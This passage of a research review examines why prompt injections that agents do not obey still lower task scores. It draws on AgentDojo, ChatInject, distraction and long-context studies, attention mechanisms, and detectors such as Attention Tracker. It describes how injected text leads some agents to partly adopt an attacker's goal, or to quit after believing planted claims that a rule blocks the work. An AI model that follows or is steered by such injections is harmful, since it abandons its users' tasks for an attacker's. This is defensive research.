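Some of the loss attributed to unobeyed text could come from runs in which the model partly followed the injection. On AgentDojo with text input, the attack success rates of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues also counted botched attempts at the attacker's action, so such attempts don't explain the three models' losses. The broader count would still exclude runs in which the model adopted the attacker's reply format or abandoned the user's task without attempting the attacker's action.

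In *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, lost at least 28 points on AgentDojo under every type of attack tested. Its score fell from 66.7% to 19.6% under a plain injection that succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, which is the largest loss at a low attack success rate. The paper attributes this drop to detours, in which the model made repeated tool calls and the run ended too early. A detour might be a first step towards obeying the injection, or the text might have confused the model without the model following it. The attack success rate cannot distinguish these, because the paper counted an attack as successful only when the agent had carried out every step of it.

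Partial obedience was common in the terminal tests. In 77% of the cases where the judge and the programs disagreed about whether an attack had worked, it was the judge that reported success. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements and found that when only the judge reported success, the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal, or begun to act on it, without producing the result the program checked for.

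### Safe stops

In some of the failed runs, the agent may have noticed the injection and stopped deliberately. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some people would prefer an agent to shut down in this situation, but their utility score still counts the run as a failure, as does AgentDojo's check of the user's task.

This could explain much of the loss for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either model stopped. The user still loses something in that case, but a developer could address it by instructing the assistant to report the injection and carry on. That instruction would not help a model that the text had distracted.

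In the terminal tests, refusals were too rare to explain the loss. The judge recorded them in at most 1% of runs for any model, and in 0.1% for Haiku 4.5, whose task score from the judge fell by 22 points. Refusals do lower the score when they happen. In an earlier version of the dataset, 98 of 100 refused runs scored zero on the user's task.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 14 runs in which the agent explicitly identified the injection, and all 14 still scored zero on the user's task. Thirteen of the runs were by Sonnet 4.6, so the spending limit may have caused some of the zeros. In one run, Sonnet identified the injection, refused to follow it and said that it would continue with the documentation it was writing.

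Other agents stopped because they believed the injection. An injected message might claim that a company rule blocks the work or that a file is missing. An agent that gives up as a result has done what the attacker wanted, so the run should count as a successful attack, even though the agent can look cautious in the log.

### Damaged documents

An injection that overwrites part of a document can make the task impossible, even for a person. This is unlikely to matter much in the tests above that used a single passage or document. Li and colleagues added their question after the complete passage, and several models scored nearly perfectly on the four documents, which shows that the answers were still in them.

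In the terminal tests, 50 of the 56 attacks add text at the end of the existing material, five add it at the beginning, and only one replaces anything. Added text can still break a file. For example, a sentence after the last bracket of a JSON settings file makes the file invalid, and any program that loads it may then fail, even if the agent ignores the sentence. Broken files could explain some of the loss that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

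An AgentDojo task could fail in a similar way if the injection replaced a detail the user had asked about. Before running any model, a tester can check that each injected tool result still contains the facts the task requires, and that any injected files still open in the programs involved.

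## Separating the effect of length from the effect of content

A dormant injection could make an assistant worse by lengthening the context or through its content. The AgentDojo losses can't be attributed to either cause, because Zhang and colleagues ran no filler control. Other researchers have studied the two causes separately, by padding inputs with blank space or by adding passages that look useful but aren't. None of them tested injections, so their results are indirect evidence, but they suggest that length matters little for an injection of a few hundred tokens and that its content is more likely to cause the harm.

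### One irrelevant sentence

An early experiment lengthened the input by only one sentence. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school maths problems that at least one prompting method could already solve, and added a sentence to each that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Jeanne needs more tickets for some fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station.

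Codex and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models tested, became much less accurate. Of the problems a model could solve without the extra sentence, at most 18% were ones it also solved with every version of the sentence. This measure is strict because a model with a 95% chance of solving each version would solve forty in a row only 13% of the time. The average loss was therefore smaller than the 18% suggests.

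One sentence adds perhaps twenty tokens, too few for length to plausibly explain the results. The results depended on how many words the sentence shared with the problem, but the size of the numbers in it made little difference.

Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information consistently improved their accuracy. The models could also still solve the problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled twenty solutions per problem, at least one was correct in up to 99.7% of cases. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text may work less well against injections, because they also contain instructions. Li and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction, and the open models were still easy to mislead.

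### The position of the answer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to the user's question. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the correct passage and 56.1% when given none. Its worst score with multiple passages was below 56.1%.

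This experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of content, although people often cite it as evidence about length. Liu, Lin and colleagues lengthened the input by adding the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those that did not contain the answer, so longer inputs also contained more misleading text.

Models don't always do worst with text in the middle of the input. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, tested six positions in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, but some found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. In 2025, Chroma tried eleven positions in a simple search task and found no notable difference. An injection can also move useful text to a different position. Filler of the same length moves it by the same amount, which is another reason to use a filler control.

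### Padding with blank space

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length most directly, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information needed and the question. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs, and sums of three variables chosen from a list of fifty.

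A model might fail such a test because it can't find the information. To check for this, Du and colleagues separately asked two open models to copy out the information and the question exactly. With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them was 24% lower than without padding.

The essays could still have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. Performance generally improved but remained well below the level without padding. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral 7B lost 30 on the maths problems. Moving the whitespace to the front, which put the information next to the question, still left losses of up to 20 points.

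In a further test, the researchers masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the original problem, but the question still came thousands of positions after the information. The table shows the points lost.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, 3,750 masked tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 | Mistral 7B, 3,750 | Mistral 7B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 11.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| School maths | 1.7 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 15.1 |
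| Multiple choice | 11.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 5.5 | 50.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

These losses can't come from the content of the padding, because the models never read it. Du and colleagues connect the losses to training, where some distances between pieces of text occur more often than others.

Whitespace reduced the scores of the larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and nothing on the variable sums. Gemini 2.0 showed no clear effect of length. It improved by six to nine points on the maths problems, and its loss on programming shrank from 11 points at 7,500 tokens to about two at 30,000.

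Claude appears to be an exception, as its score on the multiple-choice test fell from 82.2% to 14.6% at 30,000 tokens. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice. The Claude results should also be treated with caution because the paper names two different versions of the model and gives identical scores for two unrelated tasks.

Shortening the padded input improved accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information from each maths problem, which was padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, then solve the problem from that copy alone. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Copying also raised accuracy by about six points on unpadded problems, so the shorter input probably accounts for most of the 31-point gain, but not all of it.

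In the masking results, the largest loss at 3,750 tokens was 11.3 points. If the loss grows proportionally up to that length, a 200-token note would cause a loss of about 0.6 points. Du and colleagues masked nothing shorter, so proportional growth is an assumption, but the estimate is small even for these two fairly weak models.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma tested a wider range of models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company benefits from evidence that long inputs are unreliable, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model needn't read everything. It has published the code to repeat its tests.

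In the main task, the model had to find one relevant sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. For example, the question might ask for the best writing advice the narrator received from a college classmate. Chroma added distractors, such as the best advice from a professor or the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew with the length of the input.

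Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left the length and topic unchanged. For reasons that are unclear, all 18 models did better, on average, with the shuffled text than with the original essays and papers. A coherent paragraph about an office move may therefore interfere more than sentences about it in random order, so the control filler should be about as coherent as the injection.

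Another experiment used 306 questions about past conversations. Models answered each question once from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. All the models did better with the extract. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when given the full history. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. This comparison shows how much a developer might gain by selecting text well, but not why, since the extract is shorter and also leaves out distractors.

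The simplest task was to copy a series of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word, such as "apple", was repeated throughout except for a single different word. Accuracy fell with length for every model, and several Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input once the series reached about 500 to 750 words. Nothing in this task resembles a distractor, but the answer has to be as long as the input, so the errors may come from writing a long answer rather than from reading a long input.

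### Text that looks relevant

A few extra sentences can make a model's answers considerably worse when they resemble the information it needs. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a maths benchmark called GSM-DC. A typical problem gives the numbers of shops in various places and asks for the number in one place. Distractors give the numbers of other shops, and some of these numbers depend on quantities used in the solution.

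The study tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors and scored the reasoning as well as the answer. A solution passed only if every calculation was correct and used quantities that the model had already defined. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3 Beta's pass rate fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, but it is a lenient measure here because the arithmetic allows only five possible answers, so a guess is right about one time in five.

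GSM-DC had no filler control, but fifteen short sentences add only a few hundred tokens. Given Du and colleagues' results, that seems too few for length to explain losses of 24 points.

The damage was greater on problems with more steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe the error rate as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second exponent doesn't fit their own figures. It implies that errors should almost quadruple between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's failure rate rose only from 57% to 81%. The finding that distractors do more damage on longer problems is more reliable than the formula, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lost more on AgentDojo than on single documents.

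Related text can improve a model's answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B an unfinished sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. With no text before it, the model favoured metaphorical answers such as "love" and "football". When the sentence followed a statement that the main language in Russia is Russian, the model favoured "Spanish". Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. A related planted note might likewise clarify an ambiguous request, so a tester should allow for improvements as well as losses.

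How the text is introduced can matter as much as its topic. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked small open models yes-or-no questions about images and added an unrelated Wikipedia passage, either without comment or introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". On one benchmark, the plain passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, and the same passage with the introduction changed 42.0%. The introduction is only a few words long, so length can't account for the difference.

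The effect varied widely between models. For InternVL3 on the same benchmark, the figures were 7.8% and 7.9%. Still, the Qwen result is a reason for caution about injections worded as the user's own preferences, because that wording can lead the model to treat irrelevant text as relevant.

### How a small share of bad text does most of the damage

Removing some of the misleading text may help less than expected. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input length fixed and changed the input's composition. Each input contained one passage with the answer. The rest mixed harmless filler with passages that a keyword search had returned for the question but that lacked the answer. They tested four open models on four question-answering datasets, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

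They measured how much of the total loss occurred by the time misleading passages made up 10% of the added text:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every misleading passage did equal damage, the ratio of the accuracy lost at 10% misleading passages to the accuracy lost at 100% would be 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on Google search questions (the Natural Questions dataset) at 128,000 tokens, scored 87.0% with no misleading passages, 72.5% at 10% and 62.0% at 100%. The first tenth therefore caused 14.5 of the 25.0 points lost, a ratio of 0.58. Gao and colleagues attribute this to misleading passages drawing far more of the model's attention than filler does, even when there are few of them.

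Going by the scores from the same test, replacing half of the misleading passages with harmless filler would recover much less than half of the lost accuracy, unless there was almost no misleading text to begin with. The damage is therefore not proportional to the number of misleading passages.

| Share of misleading text | Accuracy before and after (%) | Points recovered | Part of the loss recovered |
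|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 62.5 to 66.0 | 3.5 of 24.5 | 14% |
| 40% to 20% | 66.0 to 70.5 | 4.5 of 21.0 | 21% |
| 20% to 10% | 70.5 to 72.5 | 2.0 of 16.5 | 12% |
| 10% to 5% | 72.5 to 76.0 | 3.5 of 14.5 | 24% |
| 2% to 1% | 82.0 to 85.5 | 3.5 of 5.0 | 70% |

Each accuracy figure comes from 200 questions and could easily be wrong by three points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared in most of the long-input tests, though it was much weaker in short ones. On the same dataset at 4,000 tokens, Llama scored 89.0% with no misleading passages, 89.5% at 10% and 82.5% at 100%, so the first 10% did no measurable harm.

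In practice, a developer would delete bad text instead of replacing it, which also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues tested this with two models, starting from about 131,000 tokens. They gradually removed misleading passages from a set of inputs that began with 80% misleading passages, and random passages from a second set that began with 80% random ones. As the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both sets, so the gain seems to have come from the shorter input. The kind of passage removed made a clear difference only at 27,000 tokens, when misleading passages had fallen to 3% in the first set and risen to 97% in the second.

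If an assistant improves after a developer deletes suspicious text, it might have improved just as much after losing harmless text, because either deletion shortens the input. A fair test of a clean-up method compares the two, with the same number of tokens deleted each time.

A developer either finds a single planted note or doesn't, so deleting half of it isn't realistic. The curve matters more when a memory store holds several versions of a note, as in MemoryDojo. If exact copies and paraphrases affect accuracy as Gao and colleagues' passages do, a search that deletes only the exact copies could recover much less than half of the lost accuracy.

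### When length and content combine

Gao and colleagues' scores also let us compare the effects of length and content in the same models. The table gives averages over their four datasets. "Plain filler" repeats a few short sentences about grass and sky, and "misleading" means that all the added passages were on topic but lacked the answer.

| Model | Plain filler, 4,000 tokens (%) | Plain filler, 128,000 (%) | Misleading, 4,000 (%) | Misleading, 128,000 (%) |
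|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 94.6 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |

Longer inputs hurt the two smaller models even when the added text was plain filler, but misleading passages hurt them far more. The largest model lost nothing from plain filler, but it lost 11 points when misleading passages added the same length. With random Wikipedia passages, it lost about five points, nearly all on HotpotQA, the dataset that requires combining several facts.

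These 2026 results support Chroma's finding that distractors do more harm in longer inputs. They only partly support the finding that length alone hurts performance, which held for the two smaller models but not for Qwen3-Next, at least when the task was to find an answer in a passage. Du and colleagues' problems required more reasoning, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The models in both studies are older than the ones that lost points on AgentDojo, and the effects may differ in size for the newer models.

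Length and content interact, so comparing an injection with filler in a short conversation can't show what the injection would do in a long one. A tester who cares about long conversations should run all four conditions at both lengths. If the injection lowers the score by two points in a short context and eight in a long one, while filler barely lowers it in either, the developer could reduce the harm by shortening the context, even though the injection's content causes it.

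### Which cause is likely for a given injection

These studies tested padding and distractors, not dormant injections, so applying their results to injections is an inference. Most injections are short. A 200-token note adds about 2.5% to what Anthropic's simulated Claude Code session loads before the user types anything. Based on the estimate from the masking tests, the note's length would lower performance by well under a point.

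The topic of the note could reduce accuracy more. In Gao and colleagues' 4,000-token tests, 5% misleading text amounts to one or two passages, roughly the size of such a note. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next by one to two points on average across the four datasets, which could be chance and is well below the seven to ten points lost on AgentDojo. Part of the gap may be because AgentDojo's tasks have more steps, which also made a difference in GSM-DC, and part may be because an injection contains an instruction.

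None of the distractor studies compared an order with a statement of the same facts. The best hint that wording matters is in Zhang and colleagues' document test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have failed only when the injection dictated the reply format. However, the model may have been partly obeying those injections.

| Dormant injection | Likeliest cause of harm | Comparison that would test it |
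|---|---|---|
| Short and on the user's topic | The model confuses its details with the correct ones | The same details as a plain statement, against off-topic filler |
| Short, off topic and worded as a command | It competes with the user's request | A harmless command against filler |
| Short and disguised as a user preference | The model treats it as relevant | The same text with and without the disguise |
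| Thousands of tokens long, or saved in many copies | Length, made worse by the content | Filler of the same length against no added text |

The last row covers a poisoned manual or web page that the assistant loads in full. Length could account for much of the harm, but often the attacker didn't add most of that length. If someone hides two sentences in a 20,000-token manual that the assistant needed anyway, the clean condition should contain the same manual without those sentences. Comparing the poisoned manual with no manual would mistake the effect of all 20,000 tokens for the effect of the injection.

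## How unused text changes an answer inside the model

A sentence that a model neither needs nor obeys can still weaken its answer. Experiments on small open models suggest that this happens mainly because the question itself contributes less support for the right answer, while the extra text does little to oppose that answer directly. Those experiments used irrelevant sentences, not injections. Separate studies show that models also attend to injected instructions they don't obey, but none of them measured how this affected the user's task.

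### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has an MLP, which processes each position separately, and many attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. The heads learn during training to pick out different things. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads in total. The model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token, so an earlier note can influence that choice only through attention.

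A head computes a score, s, for each token it can draw on. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The head then takes a vector v from each token, multiplies it by the token's weight w, and adds up the results:

output = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

The weights always add up to 1, so any weight that goes to an injected note comes from other tokens.

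Suppose one useful token has a score of 8 and n other tokens have a score of 0. Since e^0 is 1, the useful token's weight is e^8 / (e^8 + n), where e^8 is about 2,981. The weight is about 0.75 when n is 1,000 but only 0.03 when n is 100,000. The useful token's score would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, to bring its weight back to 0.75.

A short note causes little dilution of this kind. Adding 200 tokens with a score of 0 to the first 1,000 lowers the useful token's weight from 0.75 to 0.71. The weight falls much further, to 0.42, if one of those 200 tokens resembles the useful one and also scores 8.

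Real models don't have to behave like this, because they learn how to score tokens. If the 100,000 unneeded tokens scored −5 instead of 0, the useful token would keep a weight of 0.82. A model also has many attention heads, so one head can fail to pass on a fact while another still does. This may be why Qwen3-Next did no worse with 128,000 tokens of plain filler in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

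### Shrinking the margin

Competition for attention can weaken a preference without reversing it. Wang and colleagues, who added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about images, measured each model's margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage was roughly a fixed fraction of the original margin plus a constant:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

They derive this form from the softmax formula. Let Z_O be the sum of e^s over the original tokens, where s is a token's attention score, and let Z_C be the same sum over the added tokens. If the original scores stay the same, the added text multiplies the original tokens' contribution by Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C), which corresponds to a. The added text's own contribution corresponds to b.

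For two small models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, the fitted value of a was between 0.48 and 0.62, so the passage removed about half of the original margin. For LLaVA on one benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. With those values, a "yes" becomes a "no" if its original margin was below 1.9, or odds of almost 7 to 1. As expected, the answers that changed mostly had small margins.

Introducing the same passage as a possible caption made the margin even smaller. The passage was the same length as before, so higher attention scores for its tokens would explain the change. The good fit doesn't prove that explanation, because other processes could also shrink a margin by a constant fraction.

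### Irrelevant text and the capital of Germany

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the model. It tested five open base models on short prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", with different kinds of text placed in front. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions.

They measured the effect on the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token, before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

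| Kind of context | Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (gives a wrong answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
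| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

When the logit for "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds against any word whose logit stays the same are divided by ten. The longer sentence about computers therefore did almost as much damage as the false claim about Munich.

The average effects across the factual prompts were smaller and less consistent. A short unrelated prefix lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. The logits of competing answers often fell too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer's logit fell by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. A paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced that lead by 0.7 to 1.3 in all five models, so it was more likely than the short prefix to change the answer.

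The loss stopped growing once the prefix reached about 50 tokens, whereas simple dilution would have kept increasing it. A 200-token note would therefore be long enough to cause the full loss, at least for a short factual question.

### How the effect reaches the answer

Kukreja and colleagues found no sign that an irrelevant prefix made the model lose information about Germany. The MLPs add facts associated with a subject to the vector at the subject's position, and at "Germany" this information was practically unchanged after the prefix. The MLPs also added associated information at the irrelevant words, such as "computers".

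Some attention heads then copy prefix words to the last position, where the model chooses its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the information a head took from one prefix word and kept the attention weights fixed. The head's output moved towards the replacement word.

Copying is useful when a text repeats a pattern. If "A B" occurs earlier and "A" appears again, "B" is a good guess for the next token. When the researchers removed the first "A", the heads kept 7 to 26% of their support for "B". The researchers call this effect parroting because it occurs even without a repeated pattern.

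Other heads, in the middle layers, pick out possible answers and seemed to ignore the irrelevant text. They gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer stated in the prefix but only about 1% to unrelated filler. The prefix still changed what the middle layers as a whole contributed to the answer. The researchers replaced the output of all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position, with their output for the same prompt without a prefix. This restored 41 to 90% of the lost logit in four models but produced no measurable recovery in Qwen2.5.

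Stopping the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the change must therefore have reached them indirectly, through vectors that the prefix had already altered in earlier layers, so a planted note can affect a head that doesn't attend to it.

### Weaker support from the question

Kukreja and colleagues next searched for attention heads involved in the loss. They scored each head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant prefix by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. After excluding heads that retrieve answers from helpful text, they chose twenty intrusion heads in each model for the analysis below.

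A head's output is a sum over tokens, so the researchers could separate the prefix's part from the rest. The table shows how much, on average, a short irrelevant prefix changed the twenty heads' combined support for the right answer. The last column is the total minus the prefix's part.

| Model | Total change | From the prefix | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
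| Mistral 7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

The word "computers" adds support for itself and for associated words but takes almost none away from "Berlin". The tokens of the question contribute less to "Berlin" than before, though this drop was large only in GPT-2 XL, the oldest model, and very small in Llama and Mistral.

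Competition for attention explains part of this. The prefix took 9 to 25 percentage points of the intrusion heads' attention. In Llama and Mistral, almost all of that attention came from the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about Germany. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 XL, about nine points came from words that express the relation, such as "capital". The question's tokens can also contribute less because their vectors have changed. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest loss came from the question's last token, which earlier layers had already processed with the prefix present.

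Kukreja and colleagues also used neutral filler, exactly as long as the irrelevant prefix, as a baseline. Against this baseline, the prefix caused much less loss of support for the right answer in these heads, and a loss remained only with long prefixes in Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 XL. The extra support for the prefix's own words persisted in every model. In these heads, then, the weaker support from the question seems to come mostly from having any text there, whereas which words gain support depends on the content.

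### How much of the loss is reversible

Kukreja and colleagues tried to undo the damage from distractors added to four tasks. Two were the maths benchmarks GSM-IC and GSM-DC, where distractors had already lowered other models' accuracy. The others were HotpotQA and PubMedQA, which asks about medical abstracts.

Blocking about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of a model's heads, from attending to the added context recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. This average depends partly on which PubMedQA conditions are included. Recovery on that task is 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix that compares the methods on identical conditions. Using the appendix figure would lower the average to 52%.

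The benefit was also uneven. With eight extra passages on HotpotQA, the mask raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%, compared with 68% without extra passages. With four extra passages, the mask left accuracy at 44%. In one PubMedQA test, an added abstract had improved Pythia's accuracy, and the mask lowered that accuracy by nine points.

A second method recovered 97.6% of the loss by replacing the vector at the last position, at each step, with the vector from a run without the distractors. The researchers call this an oracle patch because it requires a clean run of the same question, which a developer facing an unknown injection would not have. The patch came only two layers before the end of each model, so it nearly amounted to substituting the clean run's answer, which makes the high figure less surprising.

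These results apply to base models of about 7 billion parameters and the smaller GPT-2 XL, and the researchers tested no adversarial text. An injection exploits a model's training to follow instructions, which base models haven't had. The researchers also tried a ten-head mask on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the short factual prompts. It changed the right answer's logit by less than 0.02 in either direction, too little to suggest that the mask would help an assistant. The oracle patch still worked on the tuned model, though.

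### Words become likelier because they are present

Text can also harm an answer by making a wrong word more likely. A model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, which *Llama See, Llama Do* calls contextual entrainment. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a fact that mentions Tokyo can make the model more likely to answer "Tokyo" to a question whose answer is "Beijing".

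The effect also applies to whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that a sentence in the prompt became more probable as output even if it was false. The effect was weaker in larger models. Switching off 2 to 4% of the attention heads reduced the effect without hurting performance.

Entrainment and intrusion can both lower the probability of the right answer. If the logit of "Tokyo" rises and that of "Beijing" stays the same, "Beijing" becomes less probable because the probabilities must add up to 1. In the Berlin example, the right answer's logit also fell. Related text can have mixed effects. The sentence about Paris raised the logit of "Berlin", but entrainment would also have raised the logit of "Paris".

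Different heads may produce the two effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 heads that *Llama See, Llama Do* had linked to entrainment for countries and capitals. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. The heads' positions are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

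Entrainment would make the attacker's address from the planted invoice note slightly more likely to appear in a list of clients, even if the model never treated the note as an instruction. No one has measured this for injections, and the trend with model size suggests the effect may be small in the largest assistants.

### Attention to injected instructions

An injected instruction might draw more attention than a sentence about computers because it resembles the kind of text that models learn to act on. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared normal inputs with injected ones in five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction. In certain heads, attention moved from that instruction to the injected one. They named this shift the distraction effect, and it was larger for attacks that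 succeeded more often. Lengthening the data without adding an injection barely changed attention to the user's instruction, which is further evidence against simple dilution.

Hung and colleagues turned this into a detector that uses only the heads with the clearest shift, about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random injected input a more suspicious score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but they didn't report separate results for injections that the model obeyed and those it didn't.

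Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, made that comparison with two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 injected inputs per model and 1,000 harmless ones. They used other language models to judge whether each reply had carried out the injected instruction.

| Detector and model | AUROC, obeyed injections | AUROC, unobeyed injections |
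|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The attention shift therefore seems to occur even when the model doesn't obey, but it is much weaker. PIShield, a detector trained to recognise prompts that contain an injection, showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace inside the model and is also easier for it to reject. A weak attention shift does not mean that the model failed to register the text.

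The harmless inputs were different documents rather than the same documents with the injection removed, so differences in wording or length could explain some of the results. Many of the tasks also asked for a summary of the document. Attending to the injection is useful for summarising the document or warning the user about a suspicious passage, so it is not necessarily a sign of interference.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of poisoned memories, found a similar pattern by measuring attention to the injected text directly. In Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, failed injections placed at the end received about 60% as much attention as successful ones. GPT-OSS-20B never followed the injections, but they still received some attention. Harmless text of the same length would also receive some, and comparing failed and successful attacks doesn't show how much.

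### Registering an instruction before deciding

An injection can also be detectable in layers that have little influence on whether the model obeys it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier applied to any layer, including the first, could identify with at least 80% accuracy whether the prompt contained an attack. In the early layers, it may have detected little more than the wording, because detectors there worked less well when the researchers disguised the text.

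To find which layers determine whether the model obeys, they took runs in which it was obeying and replaced its vector at the last position with the average vector from runs in which it had resisted. Doing this in the first 18 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers had little effect. Doing it in the later layers stopped the model from obeying in 80 to 90% of cases. In the other models, the effect was also strongest late, between 63 and 91% of the way through their layers.

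An injection the model doesn't obey could therefore influence its internal computation for many layers before the outcome is settled. However, this result comes mainly from attacks in the user's own message. When Wen and colleagues put the instructions in retrieved documents, replacing the vector changed the outcome in 43.3% of cases, but so did random noise of the same size. They suggest that the documents covered too many topics for an average vector to be useful. The experiment doesn't establish at which layer the outcome is settled for text that outsiders can plant.

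### Long tool results

The simple explanation that attention moves away from the user's request also fails on AgentDojo, where Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lost points to injections they almost never obeyed. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on 51 AgentDojo examples, using the same five small models as Hung and colleagues. Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.57, close to chance. In Llama 3 8B, where the paper examined attention directly, attention to the user's request was about the same with and without an injection.

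In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of attention heads gave more attention to the user's request when an injection was present, and Attention Tracker ignores such heads by design. Kawasaki and Lee used AgentDojo examples to train a classifier that could draw on both increases and decreases in attention, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.94. Because there were so few examples, the direction of the change was uncertain for about a quarter of the heads.

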